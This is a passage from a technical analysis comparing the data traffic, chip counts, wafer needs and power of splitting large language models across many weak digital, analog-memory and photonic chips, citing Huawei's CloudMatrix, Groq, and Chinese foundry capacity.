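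For complete systems, IBM's 34-tile design has an estimated efficiency of 6.9 TOPS/W, almost three times Groq's 2.5 TOPS/W on the same node, but IBM's arithmetic is less accurate. Lightmatter's measured 1.6 TOPS/W is below Groq's figure. More efficient multiplication also has limited value in a large chip. A MAC takes 32 fJ in the digital macro, while the B200 uses 440 fJ for each MAC it performs. If the B200's multipliers are about as efficient as the macro's, more than 90% of its energy is used for something other than MACs.

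The latency advantage of optics is also small so far. PACE, slowed by its electronics, takes 3 ns for each 64 by 64 product with 1-bit inputs. In Sun's model, an adder tree at 28 nm, the same node as PACE's control chip, takes 2.7 ns to sum 64 products of a 1-bit input and an 8-bit weight. PACE may still have a small lead, because its cycle covers a complete feedback loop and the model leaves out long wires. Optics should do better at larger sizes, where a digital design must carry its inputs over longer wires. Lightmatter's cores already process 128 inputs in about a nanosecond.

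Digital chips can also have the advantage of avoiding memory traffic. Groq's processor has no external memory and keeps its weights in about 230 MB of SRAM, or roughly 320,000 8-bit weights per square millimetre. That is five times the storage density of IBM's 34-tile phase-change chip. Mythic's NOR flash holds 410,000 weights per square millimetre. Only the 3D NAND prototype stores far more, at 4.8 million per square millimetre, or 15 times Groq's density. However, its weights have 3 to 4 bits of precision, and the chip above them delivers a little over half of Groq's compute density.

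## Spreading a model over many weaker chips, from systems in service

A chip with little throughput or memory can run a large model only as part of a group. The chips must exchange data for every token, and sending a bit to another chip takes far more energy than reading it locally. Huawei and Groq have both replaced a few strong processors with hundreds of weaker ones, so their systems show the overhead of this approach in practice.

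### What has to travel

For each token, a layer of a model passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. The length of that list is the hidden size. Pipeline parallelism, the simplest way to split a model, gives each chip a run of consecutive layers. A chip sends the activations of its last layer to the next chip and starts on another token.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer across chips. Each chip computes part of every output's sum, and the group then adds the parts and gives every chip the total, an exchange called an all-reduce. A transformer usually needs two all-reduces per layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward step.

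Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, chooses eight of 256 experts. Operators put the experts on different chips, so any chip may have to send a token's data to any other. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup that sends 7.5 KB per token to each chosen expert and returns 14 KB. For eight experts, that is 172 KB per layer, or about 10 MB per token over the model's 58 layers with experts.

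Training roughly doubles the traffic inside the model, because the errors that flow backwards are as large as the activations. Most training runs also keep several copies of the model, which work on different text and add up their gradients (the changes to the weights that each copy computes) after every step. With 70 billion weights and 16-bit gradients, each copy sends about 280 GB per step. If each copy processes 100,000 tokens per step, the gradients add 2.8 MB per token.

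DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800, an export version of the H100 with 400 GB/s of bandwidth between GPUs instead of 900. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company avoided tensor parallelism in training because of the limited bandwidth and relied on pipeline and expert parallelism.

### Energy per bit and per token

*VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) compares the energy of complete links between two processors, including the circuits at both ends. The memory figures come from *The Groq LPU, AI Inference Technology, Delivers More Energy Efficiency Than GPUs* (2024), by Groq's own engineers Raghavan, Arsovski and Maheshwari.

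| Where the bit comes from | Energy per bit |
|---|---|
| Memory on the same chip (SRAM) | 0.3 pJ |
| High-bandwidth memory beside the chip | about 6 pJ |
| Another processor, copper cable up to 1 m | 5 pJ |
| Another processor, optics built into the package (Nvidia, Broadcom) | about 8 pJ |
| Another processor, plug-in optics without a signal processor | 10 pJ |
| Another processor, plug-in optics with a signal processor | 13.5 pJ |

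A bit from another processor therefore takes 17 to 45 times as much energy as a bit from on-chip memory.

Meta's open model Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192. At 16 bits per number, the activations for one token take up about 16 KB. A pipeline sends them once at each boundary between chips. An all-reduce over *p* chips moves at least 2(*p* − 1) times as much, because *p* − 1 transfers collect the partial sums and *p* − 1 more distribute the total. With two all-reduces per layer, each token needs 160. At 10 pJ per bit, this gives:

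| Arrangement | Data sent per token | Link energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 chips, split by layers | 0.15 MB | 0.01 mJ |
| 10 chips, every layer split ten ways | 47 MB | 3.8 mJ |
| 1,000 chips, 40 stages of 25 chips | 126 MB | 10 mJ |
| 1,000 chips, every layer split 1,000 ways | 5,200 MB | 420 mJ |

For comparison, the model's 70 billion MACs take about 31 mJ on a B200 at its peak efficiency. The links add almost nothing in a short pipeline and a third more energy in the 40-stage arrangement. The last row divides the work in a deliberately crude way. Giving each chip a block of rows and columns instead would cut its traffic several-fold, but the links would still use more energy than the arithmetic.

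Low compute density forces a system toward the lower rows of this table. A pipeline of whole layers can't use more than 80 chips for this model, so a larger group has to split individual layers. Replacing a tensor-parallel group of 10 B200s would take 340 of Lightmatter's processors, and the all-reduces would send 38 times as much data in total, spread over the larger number of processors. A slow chip with plenty of memory could avoid this traffic by holding more layers, but it would take longer over each token, so users would wait longer for their answers.

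### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C processors so that each can exchange data directly with any other. Its closest Nvidia counterpart is the GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The table uses estimates from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), power and throughput figures from heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*, and a cable count from Kohli and Teissier.

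| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Main links | 6,912 optical transceivers | over 5,000 copper cables |
| Dense 16-bit throughput | 300 petaFLOPS | 180 petaFLOPS |
| Power | about 560 kW | about 137 kW |
| Efficiency | 0.54 TOPS/W | 1.3 TOPS/W |

Patel and colleagues estimate the power at 4.1 times that of Nvidia's rack, and the 137 kW is derived from this ratio. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists each transceiver at 800 Gb/s, but Patel and colleagues and heise online both give 400 Gb/s.

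The transceivers account for little of the extra power. If all of them sent 400 Gb/s at 10 pJ per bit, they would use about 28 kW, or 5% of the total. The processors use about 300 kW, at an estimated 800 W each. Splitting the work also requires switches, and the figures from Zuo and colleagues imply 448 switch chips, more than there are processors.

Zuo and colleagues report that the network's bandwidth between nodes, the servers of eight processors each, is within 3% of that inside a node, and that crossing between nodes adds less than a microsecond. With DeepSeek-R1 spread over 160 processors, they generated 1,943 tokens a second per processor while keeping the time per token under 50 milliseconds. Under a limit of 15 milliseconds, the rate fell to 538. DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 tokens a second per H800 GPU, but Huawei measured its own product, and the two companies did not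 run the same test.

Patel and colleagues argue that the extra electricity matters little in China, which has plenty of power but little advanced silicon. These conditions favour a system of many inefficient chips. However, the Ascend is a 7 nm chip, and they found that TSMC had made most of the dies.

### Groq's pipelines

Groq took the idea further because its first chip has only 230 MB of memory and no external memory for weights. *Real-Time AI with Groq's LPU* cites a Groq engineer who said the company ran Llama 2 70B on 576 chips, with 8-bit weights and mostly 16-bit activations. That is about seven chips per layer and 132 GB of memory in total. Groq (2023) reported more than 300 tokens per second per user.

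Groq used the same number of chips, 576, for Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model with 47 billion weights. *Groq Inference Tokenomics* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes eight racks of nine servers, with eight chips in each server and 144 CPUs in total. A single H100 had enough memory to serve the model to a few users, and two had enough for many users at once.

*SHIP* (Bitar, Vayalapra and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective by Groq's team, explains why the system is fast despite so many crossings between chips. The compiler decides in advance when each piece of data moves, so the chips need no routers and never wait to synchronise. One hop between chips takes 300 nanoseconds, and no two chips in a group of 72 are more than three hops apart. If each of Llama 2 70B's 160 all-reduces took three hops, the total delay would be 0.14 milliseconds, about 4% of the time per token at 300 tokens a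 second.

Keeping the weights on the chip also saves energy when few people use a model. Reading 70 billion 8-bit weights once takes about 3.4 joules from high-bandwidth memory and 0.17 joules from on-chip memory. A GPU would need a batch of more than 300 users to bring its memory-read energy per token down to the 10 mJ that the links use in the 40-stage arrangement.

Raghavan and colleagues claimed that Groq's chips were up to ten times as energy-efficient as GPUs. Two years later Bitar and colleagues, including Raghavan, conceded that systems built only from these chips don't reach the peak efficiency of Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and Nishball had estimated that Nvidia hardware tuned for many users delivered about ten times as much performance per dollar of components as Groq's, but they found Groq's silicon cheaper per token for a single fast user.

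The next generation's design addresses both weaknesses. The Groq team is now at Nvidia, which says its Groq 3 chip has 500 MB of memory and 2.5 TB/s of bandwidth to other chips. That is twice the memory of the first chip and more than ten times its 0.235 TB/s of link bandwidth. Nvidia sells the new chips in racks of 256 that work alongside its Rubin GPUs, which process the long prompts. In August 2026 Nvidia reported 3,400 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context on Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model than Llama 2 70B.

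### Would optical links remove the problem?

Optical links reach much farther than copper and can carry many colours in one fibre, so they might make a thousand weak chips behave like one strong one. Recent results partly support this. Kohli and Teissier expect a complete link using VCSELs, tiny lasers that shine straight up from the chip surface, to use about 2 pJ per bit. They favour VCSELs over rival technologies, and they projected the 2 pJ from a measured optical part that uses 0.9 pJ per bit. In *Charting the Photonic Future of AI Interconnect*, Carson claims less than 3 pJ per bit for the stacked photonics made by his employer, Lightmatter.

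At 2 pJ per bit, the 40-stage arrangement would need 2 mJ per token instead of 10, which is small compared with the energy used for arithmetic. Splitting every layer 1,000 ways would still need 84 mJ. Lower-energy links therefore make moderate splits practical, but how the model is divided still matters.

Laboratory links also still have low bandwidth. *2.5D co-packaged optical I/O chipsets on a SiON/Si interposer* (Hou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated four channels of 100 Gb/s, or 400 Gb/s in total, on a base that carries both the optical and electronic parts. A Blackwell GPU has 7,200 Gb/s to its neighbours, 18 times as much.

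Putting optics inside the package creates other difficulties. Yi and Wilkerson (2026), in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, point out that technicians can swap a failed plug-in module but may have to replace a whole processor package when its built-in optics fail. Yields also multiply, so if each of four dies has a 95% chance of surviving assembly, the package has an 81% chance of working. The processor's heat also makes microrings drift.

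Early reliability test results are better than this suggests. Kohli and Teissier cite tests by Meta and Broadcom that ran for more than a million device-hours without an interrupted link, and a failure rate below 66 per billion hours for an 800 Gb/s optical unit. Even so, a system of a million weak chips with one such unit each could lose a link as often as every 15 hours, and each failure can force a training run back to its last saved state.

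Better links also help strong chips. Madhavan, Carson and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects*, modelled GPUs with four times the link bandwidth, in groups of 1,152 instead of 72. The modelled time to process a prompt fell by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 on current hardware and by up to 5.7 on future hardware. The researchers work for Lightmatter, which sells such links, and calculated these gains without building the system. But GPU buyers can use the same optics, so optical links don't by themselves close the gap between GPUs and weaker chips.

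A Peking University team has claimed far larger gains. Zhang (2026), in *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough*, reports that the team linked programmable chips (FPGAs) with 400 Gb/s silicon-photonic transceivers and sped up distributed inference more than 100 times with a ninth of the usual computing resources. A speedup that large is plausible only if the chips had spent nearly all their time waiting for data. FPGAs do far less arithmetic than a GPU, so the factor of 100 can't be applied to a GPU cluster.

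### From digital chips to photonic and analog ones

Traffic depends on the model and how operators divide it, so the calculations apply equally to photonic and analog chips. One layer of Llama 2 70B passes on 16 KB per token whether light or transistors do the multiplication. Lightmatter's and Lightelligence's processors also convert their results to bits after each matrix product, so they would need the same digital links.

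Groq's pipeline is the closest precedent for chips that keep their weights in place, but Groq's chips can also compute attention, while arrays with fixed weights need digital circuits for it. If those circuits sat in a separate package, every layer of Llama 2 70B would send out 10,240 numbers per token and get 8,192 back. Over 80 layers this adds 2.9 MB per token, about 20 times the traffic of the ten-chip pipeline. Designers can avoid this traffic by putting digital logic beside the arrays, but that takes more silicon.

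The two systems also use chips only moderately weaker than a Blackwell GPU. An Ascend 910C has about a third of the GPU's throughput and Groq's first chip has about a sixth, while the optical half of Lightelligence's PACE 2 has 1/141. Nobody has run a large language model in service on thousands of chips that weak.

Memory could become a problem before bandwidth does. In Huawei's expert-parallel setup, each of the 320 dies reserves 645 MB for incoming tokens, enough for the worst case in which every die sends it a full batch. This reserve is almost three times the entire memory of Groq's first chip, and spreading the same tokens over more dies doesn't reduce it.

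## Estimated number of chips needed to hold a frontier model's weights

A weight-stationary system, which keeps its weights in place, needs a separate cell or optical device for every weight in the model. The model's size therefore sets a minimum number of chips, which is the same for one user as for a thousand.

A GPU reuses each multiplier for many weights. In one pass over a model with a trillion weights, each of a B200's roughly 1.1 million 8-bit multipliers handles about 900,000 different weights. The arithmetic takes 0.44 milliseconds, but reading the weights, which fill 500 GB at 4 bits each, would take 62 milliseconds at the B200's memory speed.

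Weight-stationary chips avoid that traffic, but the savings depend on the number of users. *MXFormer* (2026), a design for small text and image models, compares an Nvidia A100 with a chip that stores the whole model. The A100 moves 140 to 1,120 times as much data with one input at a time, but only 1.7 to 3.9 times as much with the largest batch that fits in its on-chip memory.

### From weight density to dies

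The French company Mistral has published a model of about this size, Mistral Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion weights, of which 52 billion are active for each token (Mistral, 2026). Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reported 49 billion active weights for the October preview.

The 3D NAND flash prototype from IBM and Micron has the highest measured density, which Narayanan and colleagues give as 4.8M weights per square millimetre. Their M stands for 1,024 × 1,024, so the density is 5.03 million. A die of 800 mm², about the size of one of the B200's two, would hold 5.03 million × 800 = 4.03 billion weights. A trillion weights divided by 4.03 billion comes to 248 dies. The same steps for the other chips in their comparison, where K stands for 1,024, give:

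| Memory | Listed weights per mm² | Weights per 800 mm² die | Dies for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D NAND flash, 14 nm logic | 4.8M | 4.03 billion | 248 |
| NOR flash, 40 nm | 410K | 336 million | 3,000 |
| Digital SRAM macro, 16 nm | 137K | 112 million | 8,900 |
| Phase-change, 34 tiles, 14 nm | 66K | 54 million | 18,500 |
| Phase-change, 64 tiles, 14 nm | 28K | 23 million | 44,000 |
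| Resistive memory, 65 nm | 3.9K | 3.2 million | 313,000 |

Area isn't measured the same way in every row, because the 64-tile chip's figure covers the whole chip. Counting only its arrays and converters would lower its total from 44,000 dies to about 12,000.

Digital chips can also keep a model in on-chip memory. Groq's first processor holds 230 MB, so a trillion 8-bit weights would fill about 4,350 of them. The WSE-3, a wafer-sized processor from the US company Cerebras, has 44 GB of on-chip memory on 46,225 mm², according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. Twenty-three WSE-3s would hold the model, with the same total area as about 1,300 of the 800 mm² dies. Only the 3D NAND chip stores weights more densely than the WSE-3. The digital chips can also load a different model in seconds. Cerebras has agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 MW of wafer-scale computing through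 2028.

### One optical device per weight

Optical devices are much larger than memory cells. The smallest optical weight in the earlier comparison of multipliers takes up 500 µm², so a trillion of them would cover 500 m², or 625,000 dies, which is three times the processor silicon in the whole reference cluster. Microring weights of 900 µm² would need 1.1 million dies, and Lightmatter's 2,500 µm² cells would need 3.1 million, before adding any converters. A metasurface with a 5 µm square for each weight would need 25 m², or about 31,000 dies, which is in the same range as phase-change memory.

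If each weight had one of the best recent heaters, which use 1.35 mW each, holding the model would take 1.35 GW, about eight times the power of the reference cluster.

For this reason, proposed optical systems for large models usually keep the weights in ordinary memory. *Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* (2025) describes a chip for GPT-3, whose weights take up 175 GB at 8 bits. Eight HBM stacks hold the weights and feed them to the chip. The design needs to read 5.12 TB/s and write 7.9 TB/s, but the stacks provide 9.6 TB/s in total, which is enough for either stream but not for both at once. Reading all the weights once would take about 4.8 joules. The chip has the same memory traffic as a GPU and needs the same export-controlled memory.

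### What the counts leave out

The circuits between the arrays take up a lot of space. In IBM's 64-tile chip, the arrays and their converters cover only 28% of the area. With the same proportions, the NAND system would need about 880 dies instead of 248. If a manufacturer also had to make the logic at 28 nm, where transistors are roughly 2.5 times less dense, the total would be about 2,200. Each of these dies also needs a flash die bonded to it.

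Storing weights at higher precision takes more cells. The NAND chip already uses four cells for each 3- to 4-bit weight. Storing 8-bit weights as two 4-bit slices, as Chen and colleagues assume, would double the number of dies. Trejo Pizzo estimates only two cells per weight, assuming that one cell can store 8 bits, which he has not tested on a real device.

Spare rows and columns to replace faulty cells would add slightly to the chip count. Spare dies matter more because each die holds a unique part of the model. If one fails, the model stops working until the operator programs a replacement.

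The largest omission is the working memory for attention. In every layer, a model has to keep two lists of numbers for each earlier token, the keys and the values, and read them all again for each new token. Weight cells are too slow to write and wear out too quickly to hold these lists. Llama 2 70B has 2,048 of these numbers per token in each layer, or about 330 KB per token across all layers at 16 bits. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then needs 33 GB. In on-chip memory at 28 nm, the cells alone would cover 43 dies. Newer models compress these lists, but Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens.

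A weight-stationary system would therefore need DRAM beside its arrays, or a second kind of array that is quick to write. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea et al., 2025) proposes arrays of gain cells, which store numbers as electric charge. These cells can take in new tokens as the model generates text, and they compute the attention products in place. However, the analog circuits add errors, and the extra arrays take up more silicon.

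### Forty-eight tiers and idle experts

Using all 48 tiers of the NAND chip once takes 48 × 360 nanoseconds, or about 17 microseconds, which limits it to 58,000 tokens a second. At that rate, the 248 dies would deliver about 116,000 TOPS with a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. That matches 26 B200s, but the dies have as much silicon as 124 B200s.

Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts that uses 5% of its weights for each token. The other 95% take up memory but no arithmetic circuits on a GPU, whereas on a weight-stationary chip they take up cells and often converters. Running the model at 58,000 tokens a second takes about 6,000 TOPS of useful arithmetic, equivalent to 1.3 B200s.

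Flash can recover much of this loss because most of its tiers are idle at any moment. A designer can place alternative experts on different tiers of the same stack, so the converters skip the experts that no token needs. If the tokens spread evenly over the experts, the limit rises to about 1.1 million tokens a second. Keeping the chips busy would then take about 22,000 people, each receiving 50 tokens a second.

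This limit is hard to reach for two reasons. First, some weights, such as those that produce the keys and values, are used for every token. To keep up, they could fill only two or three tiers of a stack, leaving the others empty. If 10 billion weights were of this kind, they would need about 50 extra dies. Second, two experts in the same stack can't run at the same time. The experts in one layer of DeepSeek-R1 would fill between five and six stacks, so some stacks would often have to run several of a token's eight experts in turn while others sat idle. *ThAME* (2026), a proposed accelerator that combines non-volatile memory with DRAM, treats the routing of tokens and the wait for the slowest expert as bottlenecks.

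Flat memory arrays have no idle tiers to exploit. A system of 18,500 phase-change dies like IBM's 34-tile chip could use each weight 3.9 million times a second, but 95% of the multiplications would be for experts that no token had chosen. The remaining 5% would provide about 400,000 TOPS, equivalent to 90 B200s, using as much silicon as 9,250 B200s. Several experts can share converters to reduce the waste, as in *Area-Efficient In-Memory Computing for Mixture-of-Experts via Multiplexing and Caching* (2026), but every expert still needs its own cells.

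*NASiC* (2026) also uses 3D NAND for mixtures of experts, on devices that must store every expert locally. Flash suits a device with few users and limited space better than it suits a data centre, because the device isn't expected to keep all its converters busy.

### Published chip counts

Published counts mostly support these estimates. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest programmable in-memory chips at under 100 million weights, so a trillion-weight model would need more than 10,000 of them. Mythic's NOR flash chip holds 80 million weights on 190 mm², so the model would need about 12,500 of these chips. Their total area equals that of the 3,000 dies in the first table.

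| System | Model | Chips | Chips for a trillion weights at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, 4-bit weights | Mistral Large 4, 1.05 trillion | 4 | 4 |
| Taalas HC1, hard-wired weights | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 125 |
| Groq's first processor | Llama 2 70B | 576 | 8,200 |
| IBM's 34-tile phase-change chip | Speech network, 45 million | 5 | 111,000 |

The B200 figure comes from Mistral's own hardware requirement, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. The compressed model takes up about 610 GB of the 720 GB on four B200s, leaving about 110 GB for attention and everything else. The smaller Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion weights, also runs on four B200s at 4 bits, but vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends this setup only for contexts below 64,000 tokens. For longer contexts, it recommends 8-bit weights on eight H200s.

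Four B200s contain 6,400 mm² of processor silicon, the area of eight 800 mm² dies. Their HBM adds roughly 30,000 mm² of DRAM, assuming eight stacks per GPU and eight dies of about 120 mm² per stack. The total area equals about 46 dies of 800 mm², compared with 248 logic dies and 248 flash dies for the NAND system.

A real installation may use many more chips than it needs to hold the weights. Llama 2 70B's weights would fit on 304 Groq chips at 8 bits, but Groq used 576, or 1.9 times as many. The rest of the memory held activations, attention data and programs.

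The start-up Taalas comes closest to the NAND estimate by using weights that can't be changed. Its digital chip has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built in during manufacturing. Wright and colleagues cite reports that it serves each user about 10,000 tokens a second, ten times as fast as GPUs, with a tenth of the power. But they point out that fixed weights don't reduce the memory traffic of attention, and that every new model requires new chips.

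Analog memory could hold more weights in the same area if designers filled the space under the converters. In the NAND prototype, the flash cells cover only a twentieth of the area the circuits need. If cells filled the whole area, and switches connected the converters to one part at a time, 12 or 13 dies could hold a trillion weights. The dies' combined throughput would be only about 5,800 TOPS, or 1.3 B200s, because each die would still have the same number of converters. Nobody has built such a chip. According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), researchers have mostly evaluated analog hardware on language models of 1 to 3 billion weights, though they have simulated somewhat larger models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-4.

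Wright and colleagues propose a more extreme design, a block of glass whose internal structure represents the weights and does the arithmetic as light passes through it. At about one cubic wavelength per weight, a trillion weights would take up less than 4 cm³ at 1,550 nm. This rough estimate leaves out the modulators, detectors and converters at the two ends of the block.

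## Estimated area, power and wafers needed to match the reference cluster

The reference cluster of 100,000 B200s performs 450 million TOPS at 8 bits. Dividing that by another chip's measured throughput gives the number of chips needed to match the cluster, and multiplying that number by the chip's area and power gives the total silicon area and power. Chip factories count their output in wafers, the round silicon discs on which they print chips. The largest standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of 70,686 mm².

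### The first pass

Lightmatter's processor delivers 131 TOPS, so it takes 34.3 of them to match one B200 and 3.43 million to match the cluster. Each has 1,398 mm² of photonic silicon and draws just under 80 W. The flash prototype from IBM and Micron delivers 2.92 TOPS, and Narayanan and colleagues estimate that its circuits occupy 5 mm². Matching one B200 would take about 1,540 of these units. Google's first TPU, which delivers 92 TOPS from at most 331 mm² and 75 W, represents the ordinary digital chip that a 28 nm factory could make instead.

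| | Lightmatter's processor | 3D NAND flash | Google's first TPU | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units to match one B200 | 34.3 | 1,540 | 48.9 | 1 |
| Units for the cluster | 3.43 million | 154 million | 4.89 million | 100,000 |
| Silicon | 4,800 m² | 770 m² | 1,620 m² | 160 m² |
| 300 mm wafers, by area | 68,000 | 11,000 | 23,000 | 2,300 |
| Chip power | 273 MW | 107 MW | 367 MW | 100 MW |

The rows are not yet comparable because Lightmatter's area leaves out the control chips, the flash chip's area is an estimate for a unit rather than a complete chip, and the flash column counts a multiplication by a 3-bit weight as equal to one by an 8-bit weight.

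### Silicon and power outside the first pass

Lightmatter's photonic chips measure 14 by 24.96 mm. A wafer has the area of 202 of them but holds only about 166 whole ones, a loss of 18%, because rectangular chips don't fill a round wafer. If defects fall at random with a density *D*, the share of chips of area *A* with no defects is e^(−*AD*). At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an assumed value for a well-run line, 70% of chips this size would work. The real share could be lower, because photonic lines are newer and the yields of chips stacked in one package multiply together.

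Lightmatter's control chips add more silicon than the optics do. They would take about 3,800 mm² per processor at 28 nm, which raises the total to 5,200 mm².

The flash chip needs two wafers for every one in the table, because each logic wafer is bonded to a flash wafer. Its logic uses a 14 nm process with fin transistors. Moving it to 28 nm would increase the area by a factor of up to 2.5, though the analog parts of its converters would grow less.

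Comparing at 4-bit precision doubles the flash figure again, because a B200 performs 9,000 TOPS at 4 bits (SemiAnalysis), twice its 8-bit rate. Four bits is the fairer comparison because the flash chip's weights have an effective precision of 3 to 4 bits. Storing an 8-bit weight as two 4-bit halves wouldn't remove the problem, because the half with the high-order bits would still have the chip's readout error, which is 4.1% of the largest output.

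A B200's all-in power is 1.7 times that of the GPU alone, and applying the same factor to weaker chips probably understates their all-in power. Lightmatter puts up to eight of its processors in a server with two ordinary host processors, and eight servers in a rack. Matching the cluster would take 429,000 of these servers in about 54,000 racks. At 200 W each, the 858,000 host processors alone would use about 170 MW, as much as the entire B200 cluster.

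### Low, middle and high cases

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter matches the B200 at | 16 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Flash matches the B200 at | 8 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Process for control and logic chips | 12–14 nm, as built | 28 nm | 28 nm |
| Density of the 28 nm digital chip | 0.6 TOPS/mm² | 0.28 TOPS/mm² | 0.28 TOPS/mm² |
| Working chips per whole chip printed | 90% | 70% | 50% |
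| Utilisation relative to the B200 | equal | equal | half |
| Site power over chip power | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9, as in Huawei's CloudMatrix |
| Flash: extra area for a complete chip | none | none | 3.5 times |
| Flash: extra power for digital circuits | none | none | 1.8 times |

In all cases, 18% of each wafer is lost at the edge. The low case uses 0.6 TOPS/mm², the density a 28 nm chip could reach with half its area in multipliers. The middle case for flash assumes that the savings Narayanan and colleagues plan in their circuits would offset the wiring and shared logic of a complete chip. The two flash factors in the high case come from IBM's phase-change chips. The arrays and converters cover 28% of one chip, and the digital circuits cut another's efficiency from 12.4 to 6.9 TOPS/W.

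| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor, wafers | 92,000 | 440,000 | 1.2 million |
| 3D NAND, logic and flash wafers together | 30,000 | 190,000 | 1.9 million |
| 28 nm digital chip, wafers | 14,000 | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Lightmatter's processor, site power | 230 MW | 465 MW | 1,040 MW |
| 3D NAND, site power | 180 MW | 365 MW | 1,470 MW |
| 28 nm digital chip, site power | 620 MW | 620 MW | 1,400 MW |

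With middle-case yield and edge loss, the B200s would take about 4,000 wafers. Their site power is 170 MW. In the middle case, the digital chip needs 10 times as many wafers as the B200s, the flash chip 48 times as many, and Lightmatter's processor 110 times as many.

The digital chip needs the least silicon of the three but uses the most power. Its power figure comes from a 2015 chip, and a modern 28 nm design would probably do better, so the power advantage of flash and photonics is less certain than their disadvantage in silicon. None of the counts includes memory chips.

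### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time from the middle case gives:

| Change | Lightmatter, wafers | 3D NAND, wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 440,000 | 190,000 |
| Lower precision target (16-bit for Lightmatter, 8-bit GPU rate for flash) | 220,000 | 95,000 |
| Control and logic chips stay on 12–14 nm | 240,000 | 76,000 |
| Yield of 90% | 340,000 | 150,000 |
| Yield of 50% | 620,000 | 270,000 |
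| Half the B200's utilisation | 880,000 | 380,000 |
| Complete chip 3.5 times the size of its arrays | – | 660,000 |

Most of these change the result by a factor of two or less, but replacing the measured density with a simulated one changes it far more. In the middle case, Lightmatter's photonic chips take 118,000 wafers. They would take 9,200 at the 1.2 TOPS/mm² projected for TeMPO and 2,300 at the 4.85 TOPS/mm² projected for the ring-based core, which is 13 to 52 times fewer. None of these counts include control chips, and the two projected densities are for lower precision.

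Much of the reduction depends on modulators that have not been demonstrated. With standard foundry parts, TeMPO's design would take 62,000 wafers, still about half the figure for the measured chip. Estimates of the wafers photonics needs range from about as many as Nvidia needs, based on the projection, to more than 100 times as many, based on the measured chip.

### Ordinary wafers

China's largest contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), had a monthly capacity of 1.116 million 200 mm-equivalent wafers in the third quarter of 2026 (World Journal's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*), equal in area to about 496,000 wafers of 300 mm. That total includes everything from old power chips to the 7 nm class, so the 28 nm share would be smaller.

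In 2023 the industry association SEMI forecast that China's total 300 mm capacity would reach 2.4 million wafers a month in 2026. A separate SEMI forecast, reported by the Chinese trade site ijiwei, put the country's 200 mm capacity at more than 1.7 million wafers a month, equal in area to about 760,000 wafers of 300 mm. Both totals include memory and other chips, and both forecasts predate the current boom.

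| Part, middle case | Wafers | Per month over a year | Existing capacity per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm digital chips | 40,000 | 3,300 | SMIC, 496,000 |
| Flash system, logic | 95,000 | 7,900 | SMIC, 496,000 |
| Flash system, memory | 95,000 | 7,900 | China's main flash maker, about 200,000 |
| Lightmatter, control chips | 322,000 | 27,000 | SMIC, 496,000 |
| Lightmatter, photonic chips | 118,000 | 9,900 | see below |

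By this measure, silicon supply doesn't rule out any of the three. Even Lightmatter's control chips would take about 5% of SMIC's output for a year. Cost doesn't rule them out either. SMIC's revenue of $3.19 billion on 3.033 million wafers works out to roughly $2,400 per 300 mm wafer, so 440,000 wafers would cost about $1 billion at average prices. Photonic wafers would probably cost more, and packaging, testing, lasers and servers would be the larger expense.

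Spare capacity is much smaller. SMIC ran at 97.3% of capacity in that quarter, leaving about 13,000 wafers a month unused. That would be enough for the digital chips and the flash system's logic if the idle lines could make them, but it is only half of what Lightmatter's control chips need.

A quarter earlier, SMIC could not fully meet demand and was raising prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Hua Hong, the second-largest Chinese foundry, was running at 102.8% of capacity. SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said in November that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028 (Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Any bypass begun now would therefore displace other chips, including parts for conventional AI servers.

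The flash design also competes with digital chips for the same wafers. It needs 11,000 logic wafers at 14 nm in the first pass. Groq's first processor, also made at 14 nm, would match the cluster with about 6,200 wafers and offer better precision.

### Photonic and lithium niobate lines

Not every idle factory can make photonic chips. The chips need process steps that ordinary logic lines lack, such as those for germanium detectors and low-loss waveguides, and the Chinese lines equipped for them are small.

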